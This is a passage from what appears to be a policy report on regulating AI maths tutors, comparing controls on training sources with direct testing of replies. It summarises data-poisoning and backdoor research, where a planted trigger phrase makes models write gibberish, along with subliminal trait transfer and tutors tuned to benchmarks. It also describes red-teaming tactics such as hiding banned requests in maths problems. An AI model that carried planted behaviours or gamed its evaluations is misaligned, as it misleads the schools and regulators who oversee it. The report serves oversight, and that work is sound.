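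Drafters would also need to decide whose store of material counts. Oak National Academy's *Oak Curriculum MCP* lets teachers connect their own AI assistant to Oak's lessons. A general assistant connected this way has an approved source, but it may still be able to search the web in the same conversation. The rule's trigger would have to depend on everything the assistant can retrieve from. Otherwise, a company could add one good library to an open-web chatbot and call the result controlled.

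Whatever triggers the review, a record of the retrieved passages would make it more useful. If a company logged the question, the passages and the reply together, an inspector looking at a wrong answer about 1/2 + 1/3 could see whether the textbook, the search or the model caused it, instead of having to guess from a list of approved documents. The company could then correct the book, change how it splits the chapters or rewrite its instructions.

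## Whether controlled training data makes a model reliable

Even if a developer could prove that it had trained a base model only on text checked by a named body, the model would still give pupils some false answers. Checking the training data removes some causes of error but not others, so the value of a training-data trigger depends on which causes are responsible for most of the harm.

### How true text leads to false answers

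Training does not mark sentences as true or false. The model learns which words tend to follow others. This gives it a great deal of knowledge, but also lets it write a convincing sentence without any basis for it. After training on thousands of sentences that give somebody's date of birth, it can easily write one about a person who barely appears in its training data.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates. Kalai and colleagues then proved that models would make errors like this even if their training text contained no errors.

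The proof compares writing with an easier task, sorting statements into true and false. Take an even mixture of true statements from the training data and plausible false ones picked at random. A language model can sort them by accepting every statement to which it gives a high enough probability. If it can't tell the two kinds apart, it will also write false statements when it generates text. In simplified form:

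error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid answers and E the number of plausible wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures how poorly the model's probabilities match its training text, and ordinary training keeps it small. A birthday question has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so V/E is about 0.005. A model that misclassified 10% of birthday statements would therefore get nearly 20% of birthdays wrong, or more.

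True birthdays are hard to tell from false ones because nothing about a name predicts the date. For facts like this, the error rate after basic training should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the data. If a fifth of the birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about a fifth of all the birthdays wrong.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier version of the argument, gives no statistical reason to expect made-up answers about facts that appear repeatedly in the training data, or about anything that follows a rule, such as arithmetic. By this reasoning, a tutor is less likely to make up an answer when explaining 1/2 + 1/3 than when a pupil asks when the local mill closed.

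Controlled data could even make a model more likely to get minor facts wrong. There are far fewer approved textbooks than web pages, and a minor fact may appear in only one textbook while the web repeats it many times. This follows from the theory, not from an experiment. The theory also describes a model before its later training, when a developer can teach it to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to do so, because most of the tests they compete on give no marks for that answer, so a model scores better by guessing.

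Other errors come from the model's design or from unfamiliar questions. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it wrongly answered two or three every time. DeepSeek-R1, which works through problems step by step, counts letters reliably, although the two models probably learned from similar text. A survey, *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), reports that models often rely on cues such as a keyword or the word "not", which work on questions like those in the training data but fail on others.

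*AFCS* (2026) points out that a model can also be unable to produce a fact that is in its training text. *PretrainRL* (2026) attributes most factual errors to the training method and uneven coverage of facts, rather than to polluted data. A reviewer could find every page accurate without ruling out any of these causes.

### Small amounts of bad text

Polluted data does cause errors, though, and a very small amount may be enough. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of the tokens in The Pile, a popular collection of training text, with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors, but they scored as well as clean models on the open benchmarks that developers routinely use to test medical models.

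This is probably the best evidence for paying attention to sources, because a regulator who relied on those benchmarks would have approved the corrupted models. But the same researchers caught the problem by checking the models' answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established medical relationships. This check flagged 91.9% of the harmful content, though their figures imply that about one flag in five was a false alarm. So the evidence counts against general exam-style benchmarks more than against testing itself.

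A small number of bad pages can affect a model even when its training dataset is very large. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted documents in the training data of models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. A few hundred documents had about the same effect on all of them, even though the largest models learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers found the same pattern when they planted examples in fine-tuning data.

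The result does not show that a few hundred documents can corrupt a model of any size, because current leading models are probably much larger than the 13 billion parameters tested. The planted behaviour in the main experiment was also crude. The models wrote gibberish when a certain phrase appeared and behaved normally otherwise. It could be harder to teach a model a false rule for fractions when thousands of pages give the right one. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

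If the number of planted documents needed really does stay small, spot checks on training data would be almost useless against sabotage. Suppose a billion documents include 250 planted ones. An inspector who read 10,000 at random would have about a 1 in 400 chance of finding any. Controlling the sources would help only if the checkers controlled every way into the dataset or read all of it.

Both experiments tested deliberate corruption. The forum posts that add the tops and the bottoms of fractions are honest mistakes, and correct explanations probably outnumber them. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, briefly checked for a similar pattern in Common Crawl. They took questions in four subjects from a standard exam-style benchmark, searched for pages with matching keywords, and had a language model judge whether each page supported the right answer.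 In astronomy, the averages were about 2 supporting pages and 0.14 contradicting ones. Supporting pages were at least ten times as common as contradicting ones in all four subjects, although most pages did neither. The check was small and did not cover school maths, where common misconceptions may be more frequent.

### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

A rule about controlled sources relies on the assumption that a checker can judge training text by reading it. That assumption is weaker for text that another model wrote. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up a trait from another model's output even when the output has no visible connection to that trait, an effect they called subliminal learning.

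*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators, then fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes names cats far more often than it did before fine-tuning. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues also used code and written reasoning in place of numbers.

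According to the summary in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), the transfer worked when the teacher and the student shared a base model. Cloud and colleagues explained this mathematically. If the two models start from the same internal numbers, training the student to imitate the teacher's output moves the student's numbers toward the teacher's, which can also pass on traits not mentioned in the output.

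Nief and colleagues think the effect is too fragile to be a dependable channel. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the model unchanged. The effect appeared or disappeared depending on the size of the add-on, and it disappeared when they fine-tuned the whole model. It also depended on the system prompt. In one test, a student model named wolves 8.9% of the time before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, it named them 50.4% of the time when given the system prompt used in fine-tuning and 12.9% of the time with no system prompt.

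Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) disagree on part of this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They got a transfer while fine-tuning a whole model, and weaker transfers between models that had less in common. They counted a student as affected if it favoured the teacher's animal more than any comparison student taught by an unbiased teacher did.

| Teacher and student (small models) | Students affected | Typical rise in preference among those affected |
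|---|---|---|
| The same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting numbers, training text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting numbers and different order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Another paper, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), reports no transfer between two model families in either direction. In these studies, the effect was much stronger when the models shared a base model.

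Skills can pass this way too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), researchers trained a teacher model to count letters in words, then fine-tuned a student, a copy of the same base model, on the teacher's answers to general instructions. In the stronger of two set-ups, the student's letter-counting accuracy rose by 32.5 percentage points to 59.8%. A student built on a different base model did not improve.

When a model is trained on text that a model wrote, it matters more which model wrote the text than what a reader can see in it. If a tutor company fine-tunes a rented model on practice dialogues written by an earlier version of the same model, those dialogues would count as a controlled source. But a panel of maths teachers could read and approve every dialogue and still miss a trait that the tutor picks up from them.

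Testing the model that wrote the dialogues might not show what it passes on to a model trained on them either. Tang and colleagues gave teacher models a preference in different ways and found that some teachers with a stronger preference passed on less of it. They concluded that predicting what a teacher passes on requires looking at its training data as well as its behaviour.

The experiments mostly involve favourite animals, and none shows a tutor learning a wrong method for adding fractions. They are a good reason to record which model wrote each batch of synthetic text and which base model that model was built on, but a much weaker reason to withhold a tutor.

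### Textbook-style training data

Some developers have tried to build better models by choosing their training text carefully. The best-known early example is phi-1, a small model for writing Python programs. Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft (*Textbooks Are All You Need*, 2023) built it because they thought most code on the web was poor teaching material. Much of that code depends on missing files, does little more than set options, or makes its logic hard to follow. They trained phi-1 on about 7 billion tokens, when some rival models had used hundreds of billions. It solved 50.6% of the problems in HumanEval, a standard test of short programming tasks, compared with 47% for the much larger GPT-3.5.

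The title "Textbooks Are All You Need" is misleading, because about 6 billion of phi-1's training tokens were code from public websites. GPT-4 rated the educational value of roughly 100,000 samples, and the researchers trained a filter on those ratings to select the code. The textbooks made up less than 1 billion tokens, and GPT-3.5 wrote them, with what the researchers called a high error rate. Nobody checked them as a state board would check a textbook. The success of phi-1 is therefore evidence for clear, varied, explanatory training text, but very little evidence about controlled sources. If anything, it shows that a model can do well on a narrow task despite many mistakes in its textbooks.

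Smaller versions of the model scored 12.19% on HumanEval when trained on unfiltered code and 17.68% when trained on filtered code, with far less training. Adding the synthetic textbooks raised the score to 20.12%. In the full-sized model, the largest gain came from a final round of fine-tuning on exercises, also written by GPT-3.5, which raised the score from 29% to 50.6%.

Carefully selected training data did not give phi-1 broad knowledge, and it struggled with less common programming tools. It also did much worse when a request contained grammatical mistakes, and in one example it managed a task with three steps but failed when the researchers added a fourth. Gunasekar and colleagues suspected that their filtering was partly to blame for its trouble with ordinary language, because it had removed messier text. A similar weakness would be a serious fault in a tutor, because twelve-year-olds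 often write informally and make mistakes.

Later models had similar limits. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a successor that reasoned about as well as much larger models but still made up facts, a problem that its developers said "cannot be eliminated completely". The *1.5-Pints Technical Report* (2024) describes another project that emphasised quality but took about 40% of its training text from general web pages.

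In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), training on synthetic text written in a teaching style improved models' scores on general knowledge and reading comprehension. These models scored lower than models trained on web text on tests of everyday common sense, and the researchers had to add original web text to recover that ability. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026) reports gains from organising synthetic text into whole books, but the researchers trained each version only once, so chance may explain part of the gains.

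*It's All Training* (2026) describes the project that comes closest to fully controlled training data. The project's model learned only from synthetic text, in which every fact to be memorised came from a Wikipedia passage. The developers argue that such a model should make up fewer facts than one trained on web pages or on unchecked synthetic text, because a model that writes training text without a source can pass on facts it invented. The reasoning is plausible, but Wikipedia is open web text that almost anyone can edit, so a strict training-data rule would flag this model as well.

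### What filtering changes

Filtering is much cheaper than writing new text, and most leading developers already do some of it. In *TBDFiltering* (2026), models trained on quality-filtered web text did significantly better on eight common tasks than models trained on a random selection.

Mohri and colleagues found that this advantage shrinks as developers use more computing. They trained models of many sizes on a sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it, the strictest of which kept about 2% of the text. Small models did better with filtered text. Larger models that went over the text enough times did best with the full sample, and some benefited from extra pages whose words had been shuffled into random order. For the whole of Common Crawl, they estimated that unfiltered text would do better only with about 2,000 times the computing used in the largest training runs they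 cite, so filtering still helps for now.

The researchers mainly measured how well a model predicted new text, which is a poor guide to whether it tells pupils the truth. They expect that a model of any size would learn the wrong capital for France from enough pages that stated it. The filters they tested remove things like repetition and non-English pages, so a well-written page with a false claim would pass most of them.

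Filters work best at keeping a whole subject out. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest models then scored near chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered out biology that could help someone make a weapon, using models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models lacked that knowledge and did no worse on general tests, but they could still use the information when it was in the prompt. A tutor that retrieves documents could regain a filtered subject in the same way.

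O'Brien and colleagues also looked at models that other researchers had trained on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful content, and found that they were not reliably safer. They suggest that filtering works well for precise knowledge, which a model gets from a small part of its data, and poorly for general tendencies, which it can pick up from almost anywhere. If they are right, a developer could probably use filtering to keep a subject out of a tutor, but should not expect it to stop the tutor from flattering pupils or giving away answers.

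### What a training-data trigger can tell a regulator

This matters to a regulator only if most tutors run on models trained on uncontrolled text. The training data for GPT-6 Astra, Gemma 4 and OLMo 2 includes crawled web pages. Mohri and colleagues describe filtered text from sources like Common Crawl as the standard starting point, and Souly and colleagues write that developers typically train language models on large collections from the public web. These sources support the premise well, though none is a count of every model on the market. Developers could train only on openly licensed text, but a licence to use a page doesn't show that anyone has checked it.

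Suppose 98 of 100 tutors run on web-trained models, and 10 of the 100 give unacceptably bad answers. A trigger that flags web-trained models would flag 98 tutors, of which at most 10 would be bad. That is 10.2%, barely above the 10% an inspector would expect to find by choosing at random.

An exemption would be more dangerous, because schools might read it as a sign of quality. A model trained only on approved text could still make up answers about facts that appeared only once in that text, misread a badly worded question or miscount letters, and it might lack the common sense that other models get from the web. Restricting the training data would reduce the risk of planted documents, but a school would still not know how often the model explained fractions correctly.

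Facts about training data are more useful for answering narrower questions than for deciding whether a tutor should be reviewed. An inspector can use them to find out whether a developer filtered out a subject the tutor claims to teach, or which model wrote the synthetic text. They can also help the inspector look for the cause when a tutor repeats the same strange error.

A trigger limited to fine-tuning data would also distinguish better between tutors, since some companies fine-tune and others don't. A company that fine-tunes has the data, and one person could read all of a set as small as PeteChat's, which has roughly 1,000 examples. Souly and colleagues found that a few hundred bad examples can matter at this stage, so the data is worth reading. The inspector should also ask which model wrote any synthetic examples and whether the tutor runs on the same one.

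## Testing a tutor's answers directly

A regulator can also test a tutor's answers without examining its sources. Testers choose the questions and hold conversations with the tutor, using real or simulated pupils, and experts or another AI model score the replies. The testers compare the scores with a pass mark and repeat the test when the product changes. Researchers have built about a dozen such tests for AI tutors, mostly to find out which models teach best. They have not set pass marks, so a regulator would have to.

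### Choosing what to ask

Testers first have to decide which product to test. Most benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) test a base model with a short prompt, but pupils use a finished product with its own instructions, documents and filters. The results can be very different. In *When Help is Unhelpful*, Zhang, Ross and colleagues ran seven models on TutorMoments, a test built from real maths tutoring sessions. They gave each model two prompts. The simple one told it to use what it knew about great tutoring, and the detailed one told it when to help a pupil and when to hold back. At moments when teachers thought the pupil was ready for harder thinking, GPT-5.5 pushed for it appropriately 4.6% of the time with the simple prompt and 53.1% with the detailed one. All seven models improved with the detailed prompt. A regulator who tested only the base model could badly misjudge a tutor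 built on it.

The questions can be simple problems with known answers or real conversations that stop at a difficult point. Macina, Daheim and colleagues (2025), in *MathTutorBench*, used both kinds in seven tasks:

- solve a word problem
- turn each step of a solution into a guiding question
- judge whether a pupil's solution is right
- find the first wrong step in it
- reach the right answer after the pupil has proposed a wrong one
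- write the teacher's next message
- write that message again, with detailed instructions on how to teach

*Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment* (Kochmar, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that used maths dialogues ending with a pupil's mistake or confusion. Each dialogue came with replies from seven language models and from human tutors. Contestants had to build programs to grade those replies, so the results mostly show how well software can grade tutoring.

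How testers pick questions affects what a score means. Scale Labs' *TutorBench* kept a question only if at least three of five leading models scored below 50% on it. This is a good way to separate strong models, but a score of 60% does not mean that a tutor fails pupils 40% of the time. To estimate how often a tutor goes wrong in ordinary use, testers need a random sample of pupils' questions. They could draw one from the logs that England's standards require companies to keep.

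### Simulated pupils and real ones

The simplest test is to give every tutor the same pupil message and mark each tutor's reply. This is cheap and easy to repeat, but it misses problems that build up over a conversation, such as a tutor that keeps asking questions after the pupil has lost patience. Macina and colleagues found that most models wrote worse teaching messages late in a conversation than early in one.

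For longer conversations, testers often have a second language model play the pupil, but these simulated pupils are not very realistic. Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, took real conversations between Eedi's human tutors and middle school pupils and asked models to write the pupil's next message. When the real pupil had made an error, GPT-4.1, told to behave like a student, made the same error about 2% of the time. The best model the researchers trained on real pupils' messages did so about 8% of the time. So a simulated pupil might never add two fractions by adding their tops and their bottoms, even when a tester wants to see how the tutor handles that mistake.

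Simulated pupils also tend to learn too easily. In TutorMoments, the model playing the pupil could read the whole original session, including what the real pupil said next, but it still tended to succeed unnaturally often, which could make a mediocre explanation look effective.

*StudentSim* (2026) trains its simulated pupils on the behaviour of real learners. *Simulating Disengaged Students to Evaluate LLM-based Tutors* (2026) tests each tutor against five kinds of simulated pupil, including some that try to game the system and some that wander off the subject, with 40 sessions for each kind. Even a simulated pupil that doesn't learn like a child can test whether a tutor gives away the answer, by repeatedly asking for it in different words. But it is a poor substitute for children when testing whether an explanation makes sense to them.

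### What testers mark

A tester could start with the pupil who says that 1/2 + 1/3 is 2/5, and mark the reply for five qualities.

| Quality | A reply that fails | How existing tests mark it |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | "Change 1/3 to 3/6" | Compare a final answer with the key, or have a judge look for false statements |
| Spotting the mistake | "Well done! Next question" | Ask whether the reply recognises the mistake and shows where it is |
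| Not giving the answer away | "It's 5/6" | Take off marks if the pupil only needed a hint |
| Level | A page on prime factorisation | Check the reply against the pupil's level, or measure how hard it is to read |
| Safety | Ignoring a message about self-harm | Try to provoke harmful replies; many teaching benchmarks leave this out |

A model that solves problems well may still do badly on the other qualities. On MathTutorBench, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama solved 91% of the word problems, but it reached the right answer only 19% of the time when a pupil had already suggested a wrong one. Qwen2.5-Math, a model built for mathematics, solved 88% of the problems, but the benchmark's scoring program rated its teaching messages above a human teacher's only 6% of the time. These models are now old, but *From Solver to Tutor* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer benchmark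 for primary and middle school maths that showed the same gap between solving problems with checkable solutions and teaching well.

Testers can't judge whether a tutor gives too much away by counting how often it shows the answer, because a pupil who has tried everything may need to see it. In TutorMoments, experienced maths teachers judge each situation first. A tutor scores well if it makes the work easier when the teachers thought the pupil needed help, and harder when they thought the pupil was ready.

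Even a careful list of qualities can leave out something important. Abdulsalam and Aroyehun (2025), in *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring*, compared expert teachers, novices and seven models on 296 dialogues from the shared task. The larger models came close to the experts on their total marks for spotting the mistake, locating it, giving guidance and making the next step clear. But the models pressed pupils less for accuracy and reasoning than the experts did, and wrote longer replies that were harder to read. A tutor could do well on all four qualities and still write replies that a nine-year-old can't follow. The seven models date from the time of GPT-4, so the gap in marks has probably changed since.

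None of these marks shows whether pupils learn more, which takes a test of the pupils themselves, as in *StudentBench* (2026).

### Experts and model judges

Teachers don't always agree when they mark a tutor's replies. In the shared task, four annotators who marked the same replies reached a kappa of 0.65, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The teachers in TutorMoments disagreed more often about what a pupil needed. When several of them commented on whether a moment called for extra support, they were unanimous 68% of the time. A company that narrowly fails a test of teaching quality could reasonably say that other markers would have passed it. Factual errors and leaked answers are less open to dispute, so they suit a strict pass mark better.

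Expert marking is also slow and expensive, so most tests now use a language model to judge answers. General-purpose models have done this badly. Macina and colleagues gave several of them pairs of replies to the same pupil, one by a novice teacher and one improved by an expert. The models picked the expert's reply less than 70% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A small model the researchers trained on teaching examples picked it 84% of the time.

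More than 50 teams took part in the shared task, but even the best programs were unreliable. The programs had to label each reply "yes", "to some extent" or "no" for each quality. Kochmar and colleagues scored them by macro F1, which measures how well a program finds the examples of each label without raising false alarms, and counts rare labels as much as common ones. The best scores ranged from 58 out of 100 for judging guidance to 72 for judging whether the tutor had spotted the mistake. Accuracy was higher, at 88% for the latter, but a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 74%.

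Recent judges look stronger. Scale Labs reports that its judge, Claude Sonnet 4, agreed with human markers slightly more than the markers agreed with one another (0.78 against 0.75). *SIT-Eval* (2026) reports 84.4% accuracy for its judge, and *MMTutorBench* (2026), which uses maths problems with images, calls its judge highly reliable. Part of the improvement probably comes from asking narrower questions. Both Scale Labs and *MMTutorBench* give the judge a checklist written for each problem, and checking whether a reply mentions the common denominator is easier than deciding whether it is good teaching.

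But even a good judge can be misleading when errors are rare. Suppose a tutor gets 2% of its replies wrong, and the judge catches 90% of the wrong replies but also flags 5% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 replies, 20 are wrong and the judge catches 18 of them. It also flags 49 of the 980 right replies. The tutor's error rate would appear to be 6.7%, more than three times the true figure. People can correct this by rereading the 67 flagged replies and a random sample of those the judge passed, which is far less work than reading all 1,000.

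### Recent scores

| Test | Best score | Some other scores |
|---|---|---|
| TutorBench, six science and maths subjects (November 2026) | Muse Spark, 68.6% | GPT-5.4 Pro, 56.6%; Gemini 2.5 Pro, 55.7%; GPT-4o, 36.1% |
| TutorMoments, challenging a pupil who is ready, detailed prompt (August 2026) | Claude Opus 4.8, 83.1% | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 79.2%; Gemini 2.5 Pro, 71.2%; GPT-5.5, 53.1% |
| Shared-task qualities, average of four (July 2026) | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 82.9% | ChatGPT 5.5 Instant, 80.8%; DeepSeek V4 Flash, 80.1%; Claude Sonnet 4.6, 74.0% |

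The July scores come from *Knowledge Distillation for Automated AI Tutor Evaluation* (2026), in which Al Hannan, Garcia and colleagues trained a small model to mark replies as the shared task's experts had. All four tutors nearly always spotted the mistake. They scored lowest, from 46.5% to 63.5%, on making clear what the pupil should do next. The model was only about 70% accurate on that quality when choosing among the three labels, so a difference of a point or two between tutors means very little.

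A tutor's rank depends heavily on the test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked last of four in July and second of seven for challenging pupils in August. The tests measured different things, and the judges may also have favoured some models. The TutorMoments judge was Claude Opus 4.8, and Zhang and colleagues warn that models may prefer their own outputs. Scores also go out of date quickly. In March 2026 the public MathTutorBench leaderboard still listed only older models such as GPT-4o, and none of the three tests in the table includes GPT-6 Astra.

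Human tutors aren't a simple benchmark either. Tutors in the TutorMoments transcripts challenged pupils appropriately at only 18.2% of the moments that called for it. *TutorMoments* (2026), by Ai2, the research institute behind the test, warns against concluding that AI tutors are better than people, because the teachers had deliberately picked moments where the tutoring could have gone better.

### Failures in real conversations

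Benchmarks use questions that testers chose. In *EduWild*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied how chatbots performed when people used them for their own purposes. University and college teachers on an online course about AI had built the bots by writing instructions in plain language, and 35 of the bots had gone into real use. The researchers collected 900 conversations between these bots and their intended users, nearly all of them students. They then listed 29 kinds of failure and compared each conversation with the teacher's instructions.

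| Failure | Share of the 900 conversations |
|---|---|
| Skipped a step the teacher had required | 53.8% |
| Didn't explain what the bot was for | 33.4% |
| Gave too much information at once | 27.1% |
| Asked several questions at once, leaving some unanswered | 21.1% |
| Did something the teacher had forbidden | 16.6% |
| Gave incorrect content | 10.1% |
| Gave the answer too early | 8.6% |
| Kept asking questions when the student needed telling | 5.7% |

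GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the marking. On 45 conversations that two of the researchers had also marked, it matched their agreed verdicts well (kappa = 0.85), though the sample was small.

A test of factual accuracy would have missed most of these failures, and most couldn't be detected from the conversation alone. The judge needed the teacher's instructions to know that a bot had skipped a step, so a regulator testing for this would have to get the system prompt from the company.

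Teachers had attached at least one reference file, such as a syllabus or textbook, to 32 of the 35 bots, yet about one conversation in ten still contained a false statement. Liu and colleagues didn't check whether the right answer was in the files, so the figure can't show how much the files helped. But a source-based rule that exempted bots with teacher-approved documents would have exempted most of these bots.

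Averages across products can hide a bad one. One bot gave the answer too early in about 54% of its 113 conversations. It accounted for about 61 of the study's 77 such cases, so most of the other bots rarely did it. A regulator therefore has to test each tutor separately, even if several run on the same base model.

The researchers then tried to fix the six most common failures with extra instructions. They recruited 200 college students to act as the intended users, and half used the original bots while half used the revised ones. The average number of these failures per conversation fell from 1.41 to 0.49, and incorrect content fell from 10.3% of conversations to 2.1%. Giving the answer too early, which wasn't one of the six, rose from 6.0% to 9.8%.

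All the users were adults, and only eight of the 35 bots were mainly for teaching. Others answered questions about a course or helped with tasks. These rates are a good guide to the kinds of failure a test should look for, but they are not estimates for a commercial maths tutor used by twelve-year-olds.

### How many replies to test

Suppose testers mark 300 replies chosen at random and find no errors. The tutor's error rate may still not be zero. If it were 1%, the chance of 300 correct replies in a row would be 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, which is about 5%. Testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%. The shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of clean replies:

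highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 / n

An error rate just under 1% would mean nearly 10,000 wrong answers in a million replies. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, testers would need to check about 3,000 replies and find no errors.

If testers find six errors in 300 replies, the observed error rate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 4.3%.

A low error rate per message can also mean a high rate per pupil. If each reply has a 2% chance of being wrong, a pupil who receives 20 replies has about a 33% chance of getting at least one wrong answer, since the chance that all 20 are right is 0.98^20, or about 67%. In a class of 30, about ten pupils would get at least one. The EduWild figures imply a similar error rate of at least 1.7% per reply, because 91 of the 900 conversations had at least one faulty reply, out of about 5,200 bot replies in total.

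These sums are valid only if errors are independent, and they usually aren't. A tutor that misunderstands a pupil in one reply will probably carry the misunderstanding into the next. Suppose the 300 replies came from 30 conversations of ten replies each, with a modest correlation of 0.2 between replies in the same conversation. The sample would then be equivalent to only about 107 independent replies, and finding no errors would show an error rate below about 2.8%. It is better to mark one reply from each of 300 conversations, if the testers can get that many.

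The pass mark matters as much as the sample. A rule of "no errors in 300 replies" would fail 78% of tutors that get 0.5% of replies wrong, an error rate a school might be happy with. It would also pass about 5% of tutors with a 1% error rate, and a company with such a tutor would have about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. A larger test that allows some errors is fairer to good tutors and about as strict with bad ones. With 3,000 replies and a limit of 20 errors, about 92% of tutors with a 0.5% error rate would pass, and about 4% of those with a 1% error rate.

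A regulator would also need separate pass marks for separate qualities. In July's scores, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 74%, but it scored 91.5% for spotting mistakes and 46.5% for telling pupils what to do next. TutorBench partly addresses this by weighting its criteria. A highly desirable behaviour earns five points, a minor one earns one, and a critical failure, such as giving the answer when the pupil only wanted a hint, loses five. But enough good behaviour can still make up for a critical failure, and a regulator may not want to allow that where safety is concerned.

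### Leaked questions and products tuned to the test

A model may have been trained on the test questions. MathTutorBench takes its word problems from GSM8k, a public collection from 2021, and Macina and colleagues themselves call this kind of test "popular, saturated, and contaminated". The shared task's dialogues and expert marks are public too. An outsider can't easily prove that a model was trained on them, because tests for whether a text was in a large model's training data do little better than guessing.

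Testers can avoid most of this by keeping questions private, which is why Scale Labs says it uses private datasets. However, once a tester types a question into a company's product, the company can log it. Fresh questions for every round are safer, and in school maths they are easy to write. A tester can replace 1/2 + 1/3 with 2/5 + 1/4 and compare the scores. A tutor that does much worse on the new questions has probably memorised the old answers. Leaks matter less for teaching quality, because there is no single correct reply to a confused pupil that a tutor could memorise.

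Tuning a product to the test is harder to prevent. Shi and colleagues found that models did substantially better on their benchmark after training on a companion dataset. They present this as evidence that the data is useful for building tutors, and it may be. But a company could also use such training to raise its score without improving the parts of teaching that the benchmark doesn't measure. Macina and colleagues similarly warn about models that learn what the scoring program rewards.

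A company that copies the criteria into its tutor's instructions isn't necessarily cheating. If the tutor then gives pupils better help, the test has worked. But the improvement can be narrow. With the detailed prompt in TutorMoments, models challenged pupils mainly by asking them to justify their answers, while human tutors were much more likely to step back and let them work alone. EduWild's rise in early answers is the same kind of problem. Regulators can reduce it by publishing the qualities they mark but not the exact situations, and by marking some things the company doesn't expect. They should also test the version pupils use, through an ordinary account, in case the company submitted a more careful one.

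### Rare harms and untested subjects

Random sampling can't rule out rare, serious harms. Suppose a tutor responds dangerously to a distressed child in one conversation out of 100,000. A sample of 300 conversations would have a 0.3% chance of including such a response, and showing that the rate was lower would take about 300,000 conversations with no dangerous response. If all 450,000 pupils in England's planned programme had one conversation a week, the tutor would respond dangerously four or five times a week.

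The usual response is red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a product misbehave, for example by posing as a child in distress or by hiding a banned request inside a maths problem. Google DeepMind's team did this for LearnLM-Tutor, an early tutoring model, and turned the failures into training examples, according to *Excerpts and Commentary On Deepmind Paper*. One bad failure is enough reason to send a product back to its developer. But red-teaming can't show how often a product will fail in use, since nobody knows how often real pupils behave like the testers, and it misses failures the testers don't think to try. Those have to be found after release, through alerts and logs from schools.

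Another weakness is that most of the teaching tests use maths, and much of the material comes from the United States. Tests for other subjects are starting to appear. Oxford University Press has a benchmark of 1,000 language-teaching tasks, which more than 200 educators in over 45 countries helped to check. Nine models scored between 50.7% and 85.5% on it. *TutorCaseBench* (2026) takes its criteria from case studies of pupils with challenging behaviour, because what helps such a pupil depends on the case and a fixed checklist can miss it.

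A regulator can infer little about how well a tutor teaches history, or works in te reo Māori, from a good score on fractions in English. The simplest remedy is to approve a tutor only for the subjects, ages and languages in which it has been tested. Pupils who speak small languages might then wait longest for an approved tutor, because few people could write and mark the questions.

### Retesting when the model changes

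A tutor that has passed a test can get worse when its base model is updated, because newer models aren't always better at teaching. A preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 53.0% on TutorBench, below the 55.7% scored by a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the difference is larger than the margins of error. Schools would probably have assumed the update was an improvement.

Some developers let customers stay on a named version of a model for a time, which postpones the problem. The regulator could require the tutor company to report every change of model or system prompt and repeat the test before pupils get the new version. England's standards already require a test at that point but don't set the method. A developer may update a model without telling the tutor company, so the company could also run a fixed set of questions every day and investigate when the replies shift.

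Testers would need about 1,100 replies from before a change and as many from after it to have a good chance of noticing that an error rate had doubled from 2% to 4%, so repeating a small test would not be enough. A model judge makes a test of this size affordable, provided that people recheck what it flags. The judge has to stay the same between the two rounds, or be checked again against human markers, because an update to the judge can change the scores even when the tutor hasn't changed.

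## Whether good test scores mean students learn more

Schools need to know what pupils can do a week later without the tutor, such as adding a half and a third on paper, and tests of the tutor's answers don't measure this. Trials that measured learning suggest that accurate replies are a poor guide to it. Several tutors whose accuracy was not the main complaint produced small gains, no change or worse results, probably because students rarely used them or used them to avoid work.

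### Taking the tutor away

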